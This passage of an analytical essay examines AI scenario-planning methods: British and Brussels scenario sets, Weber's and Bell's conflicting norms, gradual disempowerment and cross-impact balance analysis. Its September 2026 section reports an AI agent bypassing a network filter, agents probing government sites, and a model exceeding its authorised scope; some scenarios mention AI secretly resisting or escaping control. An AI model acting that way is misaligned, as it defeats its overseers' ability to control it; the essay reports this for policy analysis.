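The scores are not comparable across the two sets, although the annex presents them as if they were. The bottom of the scale rose in less than three years. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 for capability still means systems well beyond those of that year, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use. *Open Frontier* scores two points lower for capability than *AI "Wild West"*, even though its AI beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity and the earlier scenario's systems were only "moderately capable".

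The annex also has errors and omissions. It gives *Slow Burn* a score of 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3. It leaves out some changes, such as the fall in *Take-Off*'s adoption score from 5 to 4. These slips are small, but they suggest that the scores serve more as labels for the stories than as measurements, which makes them poorly suited as inputs to a model.

GO-Science deliberately excluded favourable worlds in 2023, then added *Augmented Growth* in 2026 mainly for balance. Both policies are legitimate, but an official who compares the two sets could easily mistake the new scenario for evidence that a favourable world had become more likely.

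### What the 2026 set assumes

GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, since people find more uses for reliable systems and trust them more. It concedes that this may be wrong if access is restricted, or if laws, habits or organisational problems hinder adoption. In line with this assumption, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5.

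The labour ministry described earlier could have found the missing world, in which AI can do the work but employers do not use it, by choosing adoption as an axis. For example, a hospital might have a system that reads scans better than its radiologists but still need a radiologist to sign each one because the law and the insurer require it. The 2023 set included a scenario of this kind, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. When GO-Science merged it into *Take-Off*, which scores 4 for adoption, the combination of high capability and low use was lost.

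Both sets also leave out new policies by the British government. If *Transformation Economy* included a generous retraining scheme, nobody could use it to test the effect of introducing one. As a result, none of these scenarios describes what would probably happen. In 2023 GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. A headline that Britain "faces" recession-level unemployment would therefore misrepresent *Transformation Economy*, which shows unemployment without a government response.

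*Augmented Growth* doesn't quite keep to this rule. In it, allies including the "Five Eyes" countries, one of which is Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Unless the other four agreed without it, the British government must have acted. A department that uses this scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be testing it in a world where it has partly succeeded.

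Finally, GO-Science gives no likelihoods. Many practitioners would approve, but officials need at least a rough idea of them to decide how to spend money. Suppose a measure costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage in *Take-Off* but achieve nothing in the other four scenarios. It is worth buying if the chance of *Take-Off* is above 5%. An official has to estimate that chance herself, and colleagues in another department may use a different estimate without saying so.

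GO-Science judges some probabilities elsewhere in the document. One of its main findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. This counts against *Open Frontier*, where many companies and countries compete at that level. But the document presents the scenarios as equals, so readers have to make the connection themselves.

Departments narrow the set of scenarios further when they use it. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and worked with only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. This excluded both scenarios in which AI progress slows. Slower progress would cause the most trouble for a plan that relies on AI to relieve a shortage of doctors, although advanced AI would certainly put more strain on the health service's plans in general.

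### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis with more drivers and simpler states. It listed 25 drivers, kept nine, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One question is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether 20 or more countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

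The team chose the nine drivers to be as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because this would mostly act through other drivers, such as the chance of an international agreement. It also dropped job losses because they would largely follow from what AI systems can do. GO-Science instead gave labour displacement its own scale. Using independent drivers avoids counting the same change twice, but an employment minister may well prefer GO-Science's approach because it lets her compare scenarios with equally capable AI but very different unemployment.

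The team then went through pairs and triples of answers and removed cases that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Rules for doing this are hard to get right. One rule excludes cases where, without an international agreement, a developer is a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is less than a year. This accidentally excludes a Chinese developer that is a year ahead.

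Leaving out a scenario because it seems less relevant may matter more to policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more useful for planning and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought this future unlikely. Readers who see powerful open models only in disaster scenarios may still conclude that such models lead to disaster.

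The team sorted the surviving cases into about ten stories and asked 20 outside experts to comment over several months. The team had at first assumed that a state-backed race between America and China would end in open conflict, but some experts expected a long and tense standoff, so the final version includes both outcomes. The team also revised one ending to include developers in more countries after Chinese companies released competitive open models.

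The finished scenarios appeared in July 2025 as the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. There are five, each with two endings:

- *Plateau*: AI runs short of good data and progress stalls. It either becomes a cheap and useful tool, or a research group breaks the safeguards on a capable open model and hackers use the altered versions to attack companies and councils.
- *Big AI*: a few companies dominate with closed systems. Their digital workers bring growth, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
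- *Diplomacy*: a serious AI incident slows development. Countries either continue under careful control or drift back into competition.
- *Arms Race*: the United States and China compete through large state-backed projects, which leads to war or to the standoff.
- *Take-off*: AI speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human ability, and in one ending people lose control of it.

These scenarios are presented in terms of two variables, the speed of progress and whether one actor or several develop the best AI. The presentation looks much like a two-axis matrix, even though the analysis behind it used 25 drivers and 512 combinations. That larger analysis produced endings that two axes would not suggest, but most readers will probably remember mainly the two variables.

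The British and Brussels sets have similar extremes. Both include a slowdown in which open models help attackers, and a rapid acceleration in which AI escapes control. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two groups had experts in common. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, whom GO-Science thanks, also advised the Centre for Future Generations. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* advised the Centre too, and it used their projections of computing power. Groups that had not read one another's work might have imagined different extremes.

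### An atomic bomb in the early 1930s

In both sets, each kind of AI is paired with only one or two kinds of society. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) proposed writing separate scenarios for how AI might develop and for how the world, a country or a single organisation might change. Planners would then "inject" each AI scenario into each scenario of society and ask what happens.

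Virmajoki and Laakkonen use a thought experiment to argue that even a complete understanding of the atomic bomb would not have been enough to foresee its effects. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, near the end of a world war. They imagine instead that the science came earlier and the bomb was ready in the early 1930s, when governments were struggling with the Depression and extremist movements were growing. Germany and Japan might have wanted the weapon for conquest. Someone might have used it early in a regional war, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War.

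GO-Science also describes its three levels of AI capability separately from its British scenarios, which makes it easy to place the same level in different societies. At the middle level, AI can do most remote work. In a Britain where many people are retiring and employers cannot fill their vacancies, a council that automates its payroll with this AI can move the clerks to other work, and few people object. In a Britain three years into a recession, a council desperate to save money uses the same AI and dismisses the clerks, and the government has little left to support them. Voters there might also elect a party that bans the software.

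The atomic example wrongly treats the bomb as independent of the society that built it. As Virmajoki and Laakkonen recount, American research accelerated after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. A government in the Depression might never have paid for one. A recession would likewise reduce investment in AI, so the second Britain might not have the AI that the exercise gives it. Planners would need to check each pairing, and they would have more to choose from, since five AI scenarios and four societies make twenty pairings.

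### What votes and variety can miss

Thirteen scenarios passed the checks in 2023, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five of them. Voting is a quick way to settle on one set, and it gives the experts a reason to stand behind the result. But experts who vote on scenarios one at a time don't judge the set as a whole, so two similar scenarios can both win because each is popular.

Voting can also exclude specialist knowledge. Suppose 70 experts have five votes each, which makes 350 votes, or an average of about 27 per scenario. Ten of them work on chip supply, and each gives one vote to a scenario in which a blockade stops production. The others find it far-fetched or dull and don't vote for it. The scenario is dropped with only ten votes, although the people who know most about it think it essential. A fairer procedure might reserve one place for a scenario that a minority can defend in writing.

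Members of the public joined the British exercise only after the five scenarios had been chosen. A research company asked them about these scenarios, and they cared more about safety than capability. They had no chance to say whether any of the eight rejected worlds worried them more.

Choosing scenarios for variety would prevent near-duplicates, but only if the group knows which differences matter. If the differences between the 2026 scores are added up, *Slow Burn* and *Take-Off* are 17 points apart, while *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are the closest pair, at 8. An employment minister may find that pair alike because both have mass unemployment, but a defence minister would not, since AI systems mostly follow instructions in one and secretly resist control in the other. The sum gives a point of security the same weight as a point of adoption. Choosing for variety also favours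 extreme scenarios over small departures from what everyone expects, such as a future where AI does well everywhere except in the health service.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes software that builds scenarios from an analyst's list of the actors, what they want, the events that could happen, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events. The software then searches for chains of events in which the actors pursue their own aims and the result differs from what everyone expects. It keeps one chain for each distinct outcome it can reach, rather than choosing among the outcomes.

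The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil producers act together and whether the Middle East is at war. When each scenario is limited to three events, the software finds two scenarios. In the first, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the producers impose an embargo. In the second, the producers quarrel and economic growth continues. A third outcome, with divided producers and a war, takes four events to reach, so an analyst who set the limit at three would miss it.

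They also tested the software on real cases. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from conditions on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the software produced eight scenarios. Across these scenarios, five pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that were actually at war by January 2026. Five pairs chosen at random would include those three only about 2% of the time. But random choice is a low standard, since a newspaper reader in 2021 could have named the most hostile pairs. The researchers also published after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced the rules they wrote.

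In a test on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test the software on AI, where it would probably be harder to use. People broadly agree about what closes a canal, but not about what would lead a government to nationalise an AI company, and any event the analyst leaves off the list cannot appear in the results. However, the analyst can rerun the search whenever conditions change, whereas the first British set of scenarios did not reach the public until April 2025.

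The software also treats two chains as the same scenario if they end with the same values of the chosen drivers. An AI slowdown caused by a war in East Asia could end with the same values as one caused by a shortage of good data, and then only one of them would appear. A government would want to prepare for the war by securing a supply of chips, but that would not help with a shortage of data.

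## What goes wrong when a society holds conflicting norms?

The British scenarios of 2026 give the whole country one score for AI adoption, although a hospital may refuse software that a bank uses all day. The WRR's scenarios went further and had a single view determine what happened in a country's schools, factories and courts. An author who does this assumes that one norm governs everywhere. But norms can conflict even within a court, because people expect it to be cheap and also to listen to them, and longer hearings cost more.

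A pure type deliberately leaves out conflicts between norms. This causes trouble only when someone uses the type to predict what a real country would do, because the prediction depends on how the country's people deal with those conflicts.

### Weber's spheres of life

In 1915 Weber described several areas of life in which people follow different standards. *Max Weber's 'Spheres of Life'* (Terpe, 2016) lists the six that scholars usually find in his work: religion, the economy, politics, art, sexual love and intellectual life, including science.

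Weber showed the conflicts mainly by comparing each sphere with a religion that asks people to treat one another as brothers. In a village, a rich man lends to his neighbour without interest because he may need help himself later, while a bank charges everyone interest. An official punishes any thief, while in the Sermon on the Mount Jesus tells his followers not to resist evil. War competes with religion more directly, since a soldier who dies for his comrades may feel sure his death means something. Art also competes with religion, by offering an escape from daily routine. A scientist has to explain events without the miracles that a believer may accept.

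Weber thought these conflicts became sharper as people became more consistent. A shopkeeper who gives a poor customer extra time to pay may not notice that he is acting partly as a neighbour and partly as a trader. Once he hires an accountant, he has to decide whether to act as a neighbour or as a trader. In a pure type, everyone is perfectly consistent, so every conflict appears at its sharpest. Weber did not claim to have proved that nobody could reconcile the spheres, but in a lecture published in 1919 he called the conflict between values irreconcilable.

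Weber pointed out that real people also feel some pressure to be consistent. A minister who defends court hearings by saying that everyone deserves to be heard will find it awkward to deny them to prisoners. Pure types therefore help us find the arguments that people will eventually have to face.

Scholars disagree about which spheres to list. Terpe reports that some add the family, and that some count law as a sphere of its own while others see it as a means of coordinating all the spheres. She argues that the spheres are ideal types, so the right number depends on the research question and on how the people concerned see their own lives. The disagreement about law matters for the small-claims court described earlier. If judges have standards of their own, they may defend hearings even when neither the treasury nor most voters care about them. A scenario author who leaves law off the list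 would not expect judges to do this.

### Daniel Bell's three principles

In *Modernism and Capitalism*, the American sociologist Daniel Bell (1978) reduced the spheres of modern society to three, each with its own principle: the economy, politics and culture. The principle of the economy is efficiency, pursued by breaking work into small units and counting the cost of each. The principle of politics is equality, first before the law and later in economic and social rights. The principle of culture is self-realisation, the freedom of individuals to make what they want of themselves without regard to family or tradition. Bell thought this last principle had declined into a search for gratification.

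All three principles can apply to one piece of work. Suppose a university considers letting an AI system mark essays. The finance office likes the price of 50p an essay. The students' union wants every student to have the same marker, human or not, because some lecturers are more generous than others. One student wants a teacher who knows her and notices what she is trying to say. The union and the finance office may well both support the AI system, though for different reasons.

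Bell treated the three principles as an ideal type and said that he also needed history to explain where a society came from and where it was going, because an ideal type is static. In the university's case, the principles help an author foresee the argument about marking but not its result, which may depend on a budget cut or a lawsuit. *Daniel Bell, Social Forecasting, and Science Fiction* (Seeger and Davison-Vecchione, 2023) finds a similar distinction in Bell's other work. He thought nobody could reliably predict single events, such as who will win an election, but that one could forecast changes in the main institutions and so draw up an "agenda of questions" that a society would have to answer.

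Bell's critics doubted that the principles conflict. Reviewing an earlier book of his for The New York Review of Books in 1973, Christopher Lasch argued that advanced capitalism needed a self-indulgent culture because companies have to sell things. Another reviewer made a similar point in the same magazine in 1976, and added that Bell needed a theory of how the parts of a society ought to fit together before he could call them contradictory.

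Bell placed part of the contradiction inside the economy, where companies demand hard work and restraint from their staff but sell pleasure to their customers. He wrote in Partisan Review (1978) that this produced people who were "straight by day and swingers by night". But the two norms contradict each other only if people's nights interfere with their work. Staff who still arrive on time in the morning have found a way to live by both.

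The critics are right that different principles do not necessarily conflict. They conflict when following one makes it harder to follow the other, for the same people or with the same money. Bell's principles clearly conflict in the small-claims court, where the ministry pays for hearings out of the budget it wants to cut.

Another objection concerns power. Coser (1974), in *The Politics of the Future*, noted that Bell saw theoretical knowledge, produced by scientists and engineers in universities and laboratories, as the central institution of the coming society. Coser asked what a central institution amounts to without political power. Likewise, most people in a country may hold the norm that there should be hearings, but their belief changes little unless a party, a court or a profession acts on it.

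### Four ways a conflict can run

An author who has found a real conflict still has to decide what people do about it. The table shows four possibilities, using the small-claims court as an example.

| Course of the conflict | What happens in the court |
|---|---|
| One norm prevails | AI systems decide every claim, and the ministry abolishes hearings |
| Each norm keeps its own domain | AI systems decide claims about money, and judges hear evictions |
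| People compromise | Everyone gets ten minutes with a judge by telephone |
| The norms alternate | The ministry abolishes hearings, restores them after a scandal, and abolishes them again when the queue returns |

Sociologists have found most of these in real organisations. They use the term "institutional logic" for the goals, rules and assumptions that people in an institution take for granted. Roger Friedland and Robert Alford introduced the idea to a wide audience in *Bringing Society Back In* (1991), which argues that the market, the state, democracy, the family and religion each have their own logic, and that people can use one against another.

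In American college publishing, for example, one logic prevailed. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio (1999) studied the industry from 1958 to 1990. At first, publishers judged an editor mainly by her reputation and her relations with authors. By the end of the period, they paid much more attention to markets and takeovers.

By contrast, when the government of the Canadian province of Alberta reorganised health care on businesslike lines in the 1990s, doctors kept to their own professional standards. Trish Reay and C. R. Hinings (2009) found that years later neither approach had replaced the other. Managers and doctors kept medical decisions separate from other decisions and worked together on particular projects. An author who assumed the businesslike approach would win because the government had the money would have been wrong for at least a decade.

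Compromises can depend on small practical choices, such as whom to hire. Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian organisations that lent to poor people and had to act as both banks and charities. One hired people with experience in banking or charity work, and the two groups fought. The other hired graduates with little experience of either, trained them in its own way of working, and had much less conflict.

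People who alternate between conflicting norms are easily mistaken for hypocrites. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed that scientists follow four norms: to share their findings, to judge claims regardless of who makes them, to put knowledge before personal gain and to doubt everything until it has survived criticism. Ian Mitroff (1974) interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that they also valued nearly the opposite rules, which he called counter-norms. They kept some work secret so that rivals could not take it, and some of the most respected scientists were among the most stubbornly attached to their own theories. Counter-norms can be useful, because a scientist who drops an idea after one bad result may never learn that the instrument was faulty.

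Merton himself had described something similar with Elinor Barber in *Sociological Ambivalence* (1963), where a doctor should be both detached and compassionate. She can't show both at once, so she is detached while she operates and compassionate when she talks to the family. Someone who watched only the operation would get her norms wrong, and so would someone who averaged the two and expected her to be mildly sympathetic all the time.

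In such cases, a scenario author mainly needs to know what makes people switch from one norm to the other. The doctor switches when she leaves the operating theatre. The court switches one way after a scandal and the other way when a queue builds up, and an author can say roughly how bad each has to become.

### Why a mixture need not lie halfway

A country that values two things equally need not end up halfway between two pure societies. Bell's history is a counterexample. In early capitalism, Bell wrote, two impulses were "yoked together": an ascetic one, which made merchants calculating and restrained, and an acquisitive one, which made them want more.

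Invented figures show why the combination mattered. A purely acquisitive merchant earns 100 coins a year and spends 100. A purely ascetic one, who does not care for money, earns 20 and spends 20. A merchant halfway between them would earn 60 and spend 60, so none of the three saves anything. But a merchant who is acquisitive at work and ascetic at home earns 100, spends 20 and has 80 to invest, and after a few years he owns ships. An author who averaged the two pure types would not have expected him to save anything.

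Mixing two sets of norms can also turn out worse than following either one alone. In the society where a named person must answer for every serious decision, suppose that 10,000 people bring small claims each year and judges hear 10,000, so the wait stays at two years. In the efficiency society, AI makes claiming so easy that 40,000 people do it each year, but AI systems decide each case in minutes. Suppose a third country lets AI systems decide first and gives anyone who is dissatisfied the right to a hearing before a judge. If half of the 40,000 ask for one, judges who can hear 10,000 cases a year receive 20,000. The queue grows by a year's work every year, so after three years the wait has grown from two years to five.

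The country could stop the queue from growing by doubling the number of judges. The other 20,000 people would still get their decisions within minutes, so this version might be better than either pure society. Both versions mix the same two norms but differ in the number of judges, which neither norm determines. An author describing a mixed society therefore has to work out how its parts affect one another, not just move a score from 1 or 5 to 3.

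### September 2026: racing and holding back

The AI industry in September 2026 was a good test of these ideas, because its companies both raced and held back, sometimes in the same week.

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability under its own safety rules (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Two days later it began supplying the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

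On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

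By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter five days earlier and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government sites. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

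President Donald Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That same day he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

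In a pure race scenario, each company releases the strongest model it can as soon as it can, because a rival will otherwise get there first. The race ending of *AI 2027* works this way. Someone writing such a scenario would not have expected OpenAI to stop training its best models and shelve a finished one while Anthropic and Google released new ones.

She could reasonably reply that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, and investors might not like a product that breaks into government websites, so a company that looks far enough ahead may pause in order to win. But then the race scenario fits both pausing and not pausing, so it no longer helps predict which a company will do. A better test would be how long OpenAI holds back while its rivals gain customers. A two-week pause would fit almost any theory, but a year-long pause would be hard to explain by competition alone.

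A pure restraint scenario would also have been wrong about Anthropic, because it would have included a delay to the company's next model after Amodei, its head, called for a slower pace. But Amodei had asked for coordination, and a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to one that cares less about safety. In that sense, Anthropic's launch is consistent with his essay. The restraint scenario fails mainly because it assumes an agreement that the companies and governments had not yet made.

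Three of the four courses in the table appeared that month. OpenAI sold Astra's general abilities widely but limited its hacking abilities to testers, which gave each norm its own domain. The accord was a compromise that required little of those who signed it. OpenAI's training decisions look like alternation. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, began to release Astra on 3 September and paused again later that month. Incidents seem to have triggered the pauses. The company says it will resume after the latest one only once it is confident that it has additional safeguards.

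This alternation may not amount to a moderate pace, because companies keep receiving chips during a pause. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expects for OpenAI and Anthropic, it doubles in six months. After a six-month pause, the company could start a training run twice as large as any it could have attempted before, whereas a company that had slowed down steadily would have taken smaller steps and examined the model after each. Whether the pause makes people safer depends largely on what the company learns during it.

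The week since has been too short to show whether restraint at one company spreads to the others or causes that company to lose its place. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A day later the New York City Council questioned people from AI companies about the risks. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, but it had already announced a result from that model in September, so the manuscripts do not show that training has resumed. Google had announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

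### Gradual disempowerment

In the race and restraint scenarios, identifiable people decide whether to continue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a future in which humans lose control without anyone choosing that outcome and without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that they need people. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to write songs and pass them on. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more of these tasks, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them.

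Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of the workforce, earning average wages, stops work for a year, the government loses 6% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If taxes on AI companies' profits come to provide most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10%, the government loses 1% from the same strike, so workers have much less leverage even though they still have the right to strike.

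The changes reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people can spend their profits on influencing politicians, who then make it easier to replace more people. AI systems write much of what citizens read about this. The result may be a competent state that runs almost everything through AI and gives voters no real role.

In the terms used here, efficiency prevails in every sphere of this scenario. Unlike in the earlier efficiency society, Kulveit and colleagues explain why it would. A company that keeps people in their jobs out of decency has higher costs than one that does not, and they expect those who resist competitive pressure to lose out to those who give in.

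### Could society change course?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this future is too smooth. He criticises it together with a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Both, he says, describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, and people in both scenarios mostly watch.

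Jedlička describes several ways in which beliefs about AI could affect what happens. One is that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief that AI is about to take over could instead lead people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development or governance, and notes that it could come before any decisive technical breakthrough.

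People also organise against technology that threatens their work. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were, because many are highly skilled. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

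Institutions also differ between countries, and early choices can last. An act of Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks in 1846, and the American Civil War helped replace more than twenty incompatible widths with one. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, to absorb the shock of AI differently from the United States or China, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

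The critique succeeds against the idea that society will slide into disempowerment without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe the "natural evolution" of present trends and incentives, but a strike or an election can change those incentives. Events in September 2026 support Jedlička. AI systems misbehaved, and a leading company did less with them as a result, which is the kind of slowing feedback he says these scenarios omit.

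But he also claims that the future is less likely to follow the gradual path, and his argument for this is weaker. Several of his mechanisms could just as well speed up disempowerment. Early choices in favour of AI can also be hard to reverse, as with the court that stopped replacing its judges. Jedlička also cites a study in which young children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that could not speak. Adults who grow up with such companions may vote to protect them. He says that attachment could lead people to defend AI and that resentment at lost freedom could lead them to oppose it, but he does not say which is likely to be stronger.

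Jedlička's historical examples also come from societies that needed the people who protested. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios had no other way to get good scripts. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a time when studios can get good scripts without screenwriters. They also suggest that security forces equipped with AI could suppress a revolt. Jedlička regards their treatment of conflict as marginal, which is fair, but he does not show that the suppression would fail. The Luddites had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges, even though factories at the time still needed workers.

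Differences between countries do not settle the question either. If Europe protects its workers and its companies lose customers to American competitors, Europe may abandon the protection. If European voters accept lower incomes in return, or the EU taxes imports made without human labour, the protection could last. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires competition strong enough to wear down every exception, while Jedlička's requires at least one important exception to survive. Neither has shown how strong competition would be.

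One problem with the idea of a social singularity is that Jedlička does not say how much redirection would count. OpenAI's pause changed AI development for a while, but it followed an actual incident more than a public fear of what was coming. Amodei's essay was about what was coming, yet its only immediate result was a promise to admit evaluators. The main conflict that month was also within the companies themselves, rather than between loyalists and radicals. The companies wanted to sell their models but were worried by them, rather like Bell's corporation with its sober staff and glossy advertisements.

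Jedlička concedes that he offers no procedure for building scenarios and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any upheaval. His mechanisms are still useful to scenario writers, provided they specify when each one operates. If council payroll clerks strike in 2029, while the council still needs them to correct the software's mistakes, wages go out late and the council has to negotiate. It might agree to keep enough trained staff to run the payroll by hand. If the clerks wait until 2035, and the council no longer needs them, the strike doesn't delay anyone else's wages. Gradual disempowerment is much more plausible if people organise after institutions have stopped needing them than if they organise before.

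## Does checking internal consistency solve the problem?

The teams in London and Brussels checked their scenarios by looking for outcomes that could not occur together. This removes contradictions, but it leaves scenarios whose parts can coexist for a while and then undermine one another. A country can have fierce competition between AI companies and strict rules for them in the same year. If the rules then weaken the competition, that combination will not last. Researchers can address this problem with cross-impact methods, in which they assess how each part of a scenario affects the others.

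### From probabilities to scores

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966, first as a card game called *Future*. Players threw a special die to decide whether an event happened, and each event changed the odds of later ones. Programmers turned the game into a computer model in 1968.

In a typical analysis, experts consider between 10 and 40 events. They estimate how likely each event is, and how likely it would become if any one of the others happened. A computer uses the estimates to simulate many possible futures. The estimates have to be consistent with each other, and people find this hard. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance of an international agreement on AI, a 40% chance of strict national rules, and a 90% chance of strict rules if there is an agreement. The chance of getting both would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, which is impossible because strict rules have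 only a 40% chance overall.

Weimer-Jehle (2009) notes in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that critics also objected to basing complicated calculations on expert judgement. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, of the University of Stuttgart, had developed a simpler method, cross-impact balance, in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. In this method, experts judge how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3, rather than giving probabilities.

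To test a scenario, an analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores that the other drivers give to each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if, for every driver, the state in the scenario scores at least as high as any rival. In symbols, let *zᵢ* be the state of driver *i* in the scenario, and let *Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)* be the score that this state gives to state *l* of driver *j*. The scenario is consistent if

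Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)* ≥ Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)*

for every driver *j* and every state *l*.

Weimer-Jehle's example concerns five acquaintances who can each agree with, disagree with or be indifferent to a statement, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. After scoring who influences whom, he finds that only two combinations are consistent. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. A group discussing the five people in turn could easily miss such an indirect effect.

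### Competition and regulation

Suppose a government wants scenarios for two drivers, the competitive pressure on AI companies and the strictness of their rules. Its experts think high pressure leads to accidents, which lead to strict rules. Strict rules slow new products, which reduces the pressure. Once the pressure is low, the danger seems past and politicians loosen the rules. Loose rules let a company gain by releasing early, which raises the pressure again. For each of these influences, the experts give the favoured state +2 and the alternative −2.

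| Influence of | High pressure | Low pressure | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | | | +2 | −2 |
| Low pressure | | | −2 | +2 |
| Strict rules | −2 | +2 | | |
| Loose rules | +2 | −2 | | |

In the combination of high pressure and strict rules, high pressure gives strict rules a score of +2, so strict rules pass. But strict rules give high pressure −2 and low pressure +2, so high pressure fails. The other three combinations fail in the same way.

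| Combination | State that fails | Combination after it changes |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure, strict rules | High pressure | Low pressure, strict rules |
| Low pressure, strict rules | Strict rules | Low pressure, loose rules |
| Low pressure, loose rules | Low pressure | High pressure, loose rules |
| High pressure, loose rules | Loose rules | High pressure, strict rules |

After four changes the country is back where it started. None of the four combinations contradicts itself, so a team that checked only whether each pair of states can occur together would have kept all four, even though cross-impact balance rejects them.

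This result does not depend on the choice of 2 as the score. Weimer-Jehle shows that there is usually no consistent scenario when every influence is returned with equal strength and opposite sign. The small-claims court that abolishes hearings when the queue is long and restores them after a scandal follows the same pattern.

The government now adds a third driver, an international agreement on AI. An agreement gives +3 each to low pressure and strict rules, and −3 each to high pressure and loose rules. If there is no agreement, high pressure gets +1 and low pressure gets −1, and the rules are unaffected. Low pressure and strict rules each make an agreement easier to reach, so each gives +1 to an agreement and −1 to no agreement. High pressure and loose rules do the reverse.

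There are now eight combinations. The last column of the table gives each scenario's inconsistency, as Weimer-Jehle calls it. For each driver, he measures how far the chosen state scores below the highest-scoring alternative, and he takes the largest of these gaps.

| Pressure | Rules | Agreement | States that fail | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strict | Yes | None | 0 |
| Low | Loose | Yes | Rules | 2 |
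| High | Strict | No | Pressure | 2 |
| Low | Strict | No | Rules, agreement | 4 |
| High | Loose | No | Rules | 4 |
| Low | Loose | No | Pressure | 6 |
| High | Strict | Yes | Pressure | 10 |
| High | Loose | Yes | All three | 10 |

Only the first row is consistent. In that row, low pressure still adds −2 to the score for strict rules, but the agreement adds +3, so strict rules score +1 and loose rules score −1. The agreement keeps the strict rules in place after the danger seems to have passed.

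### What the filter removes

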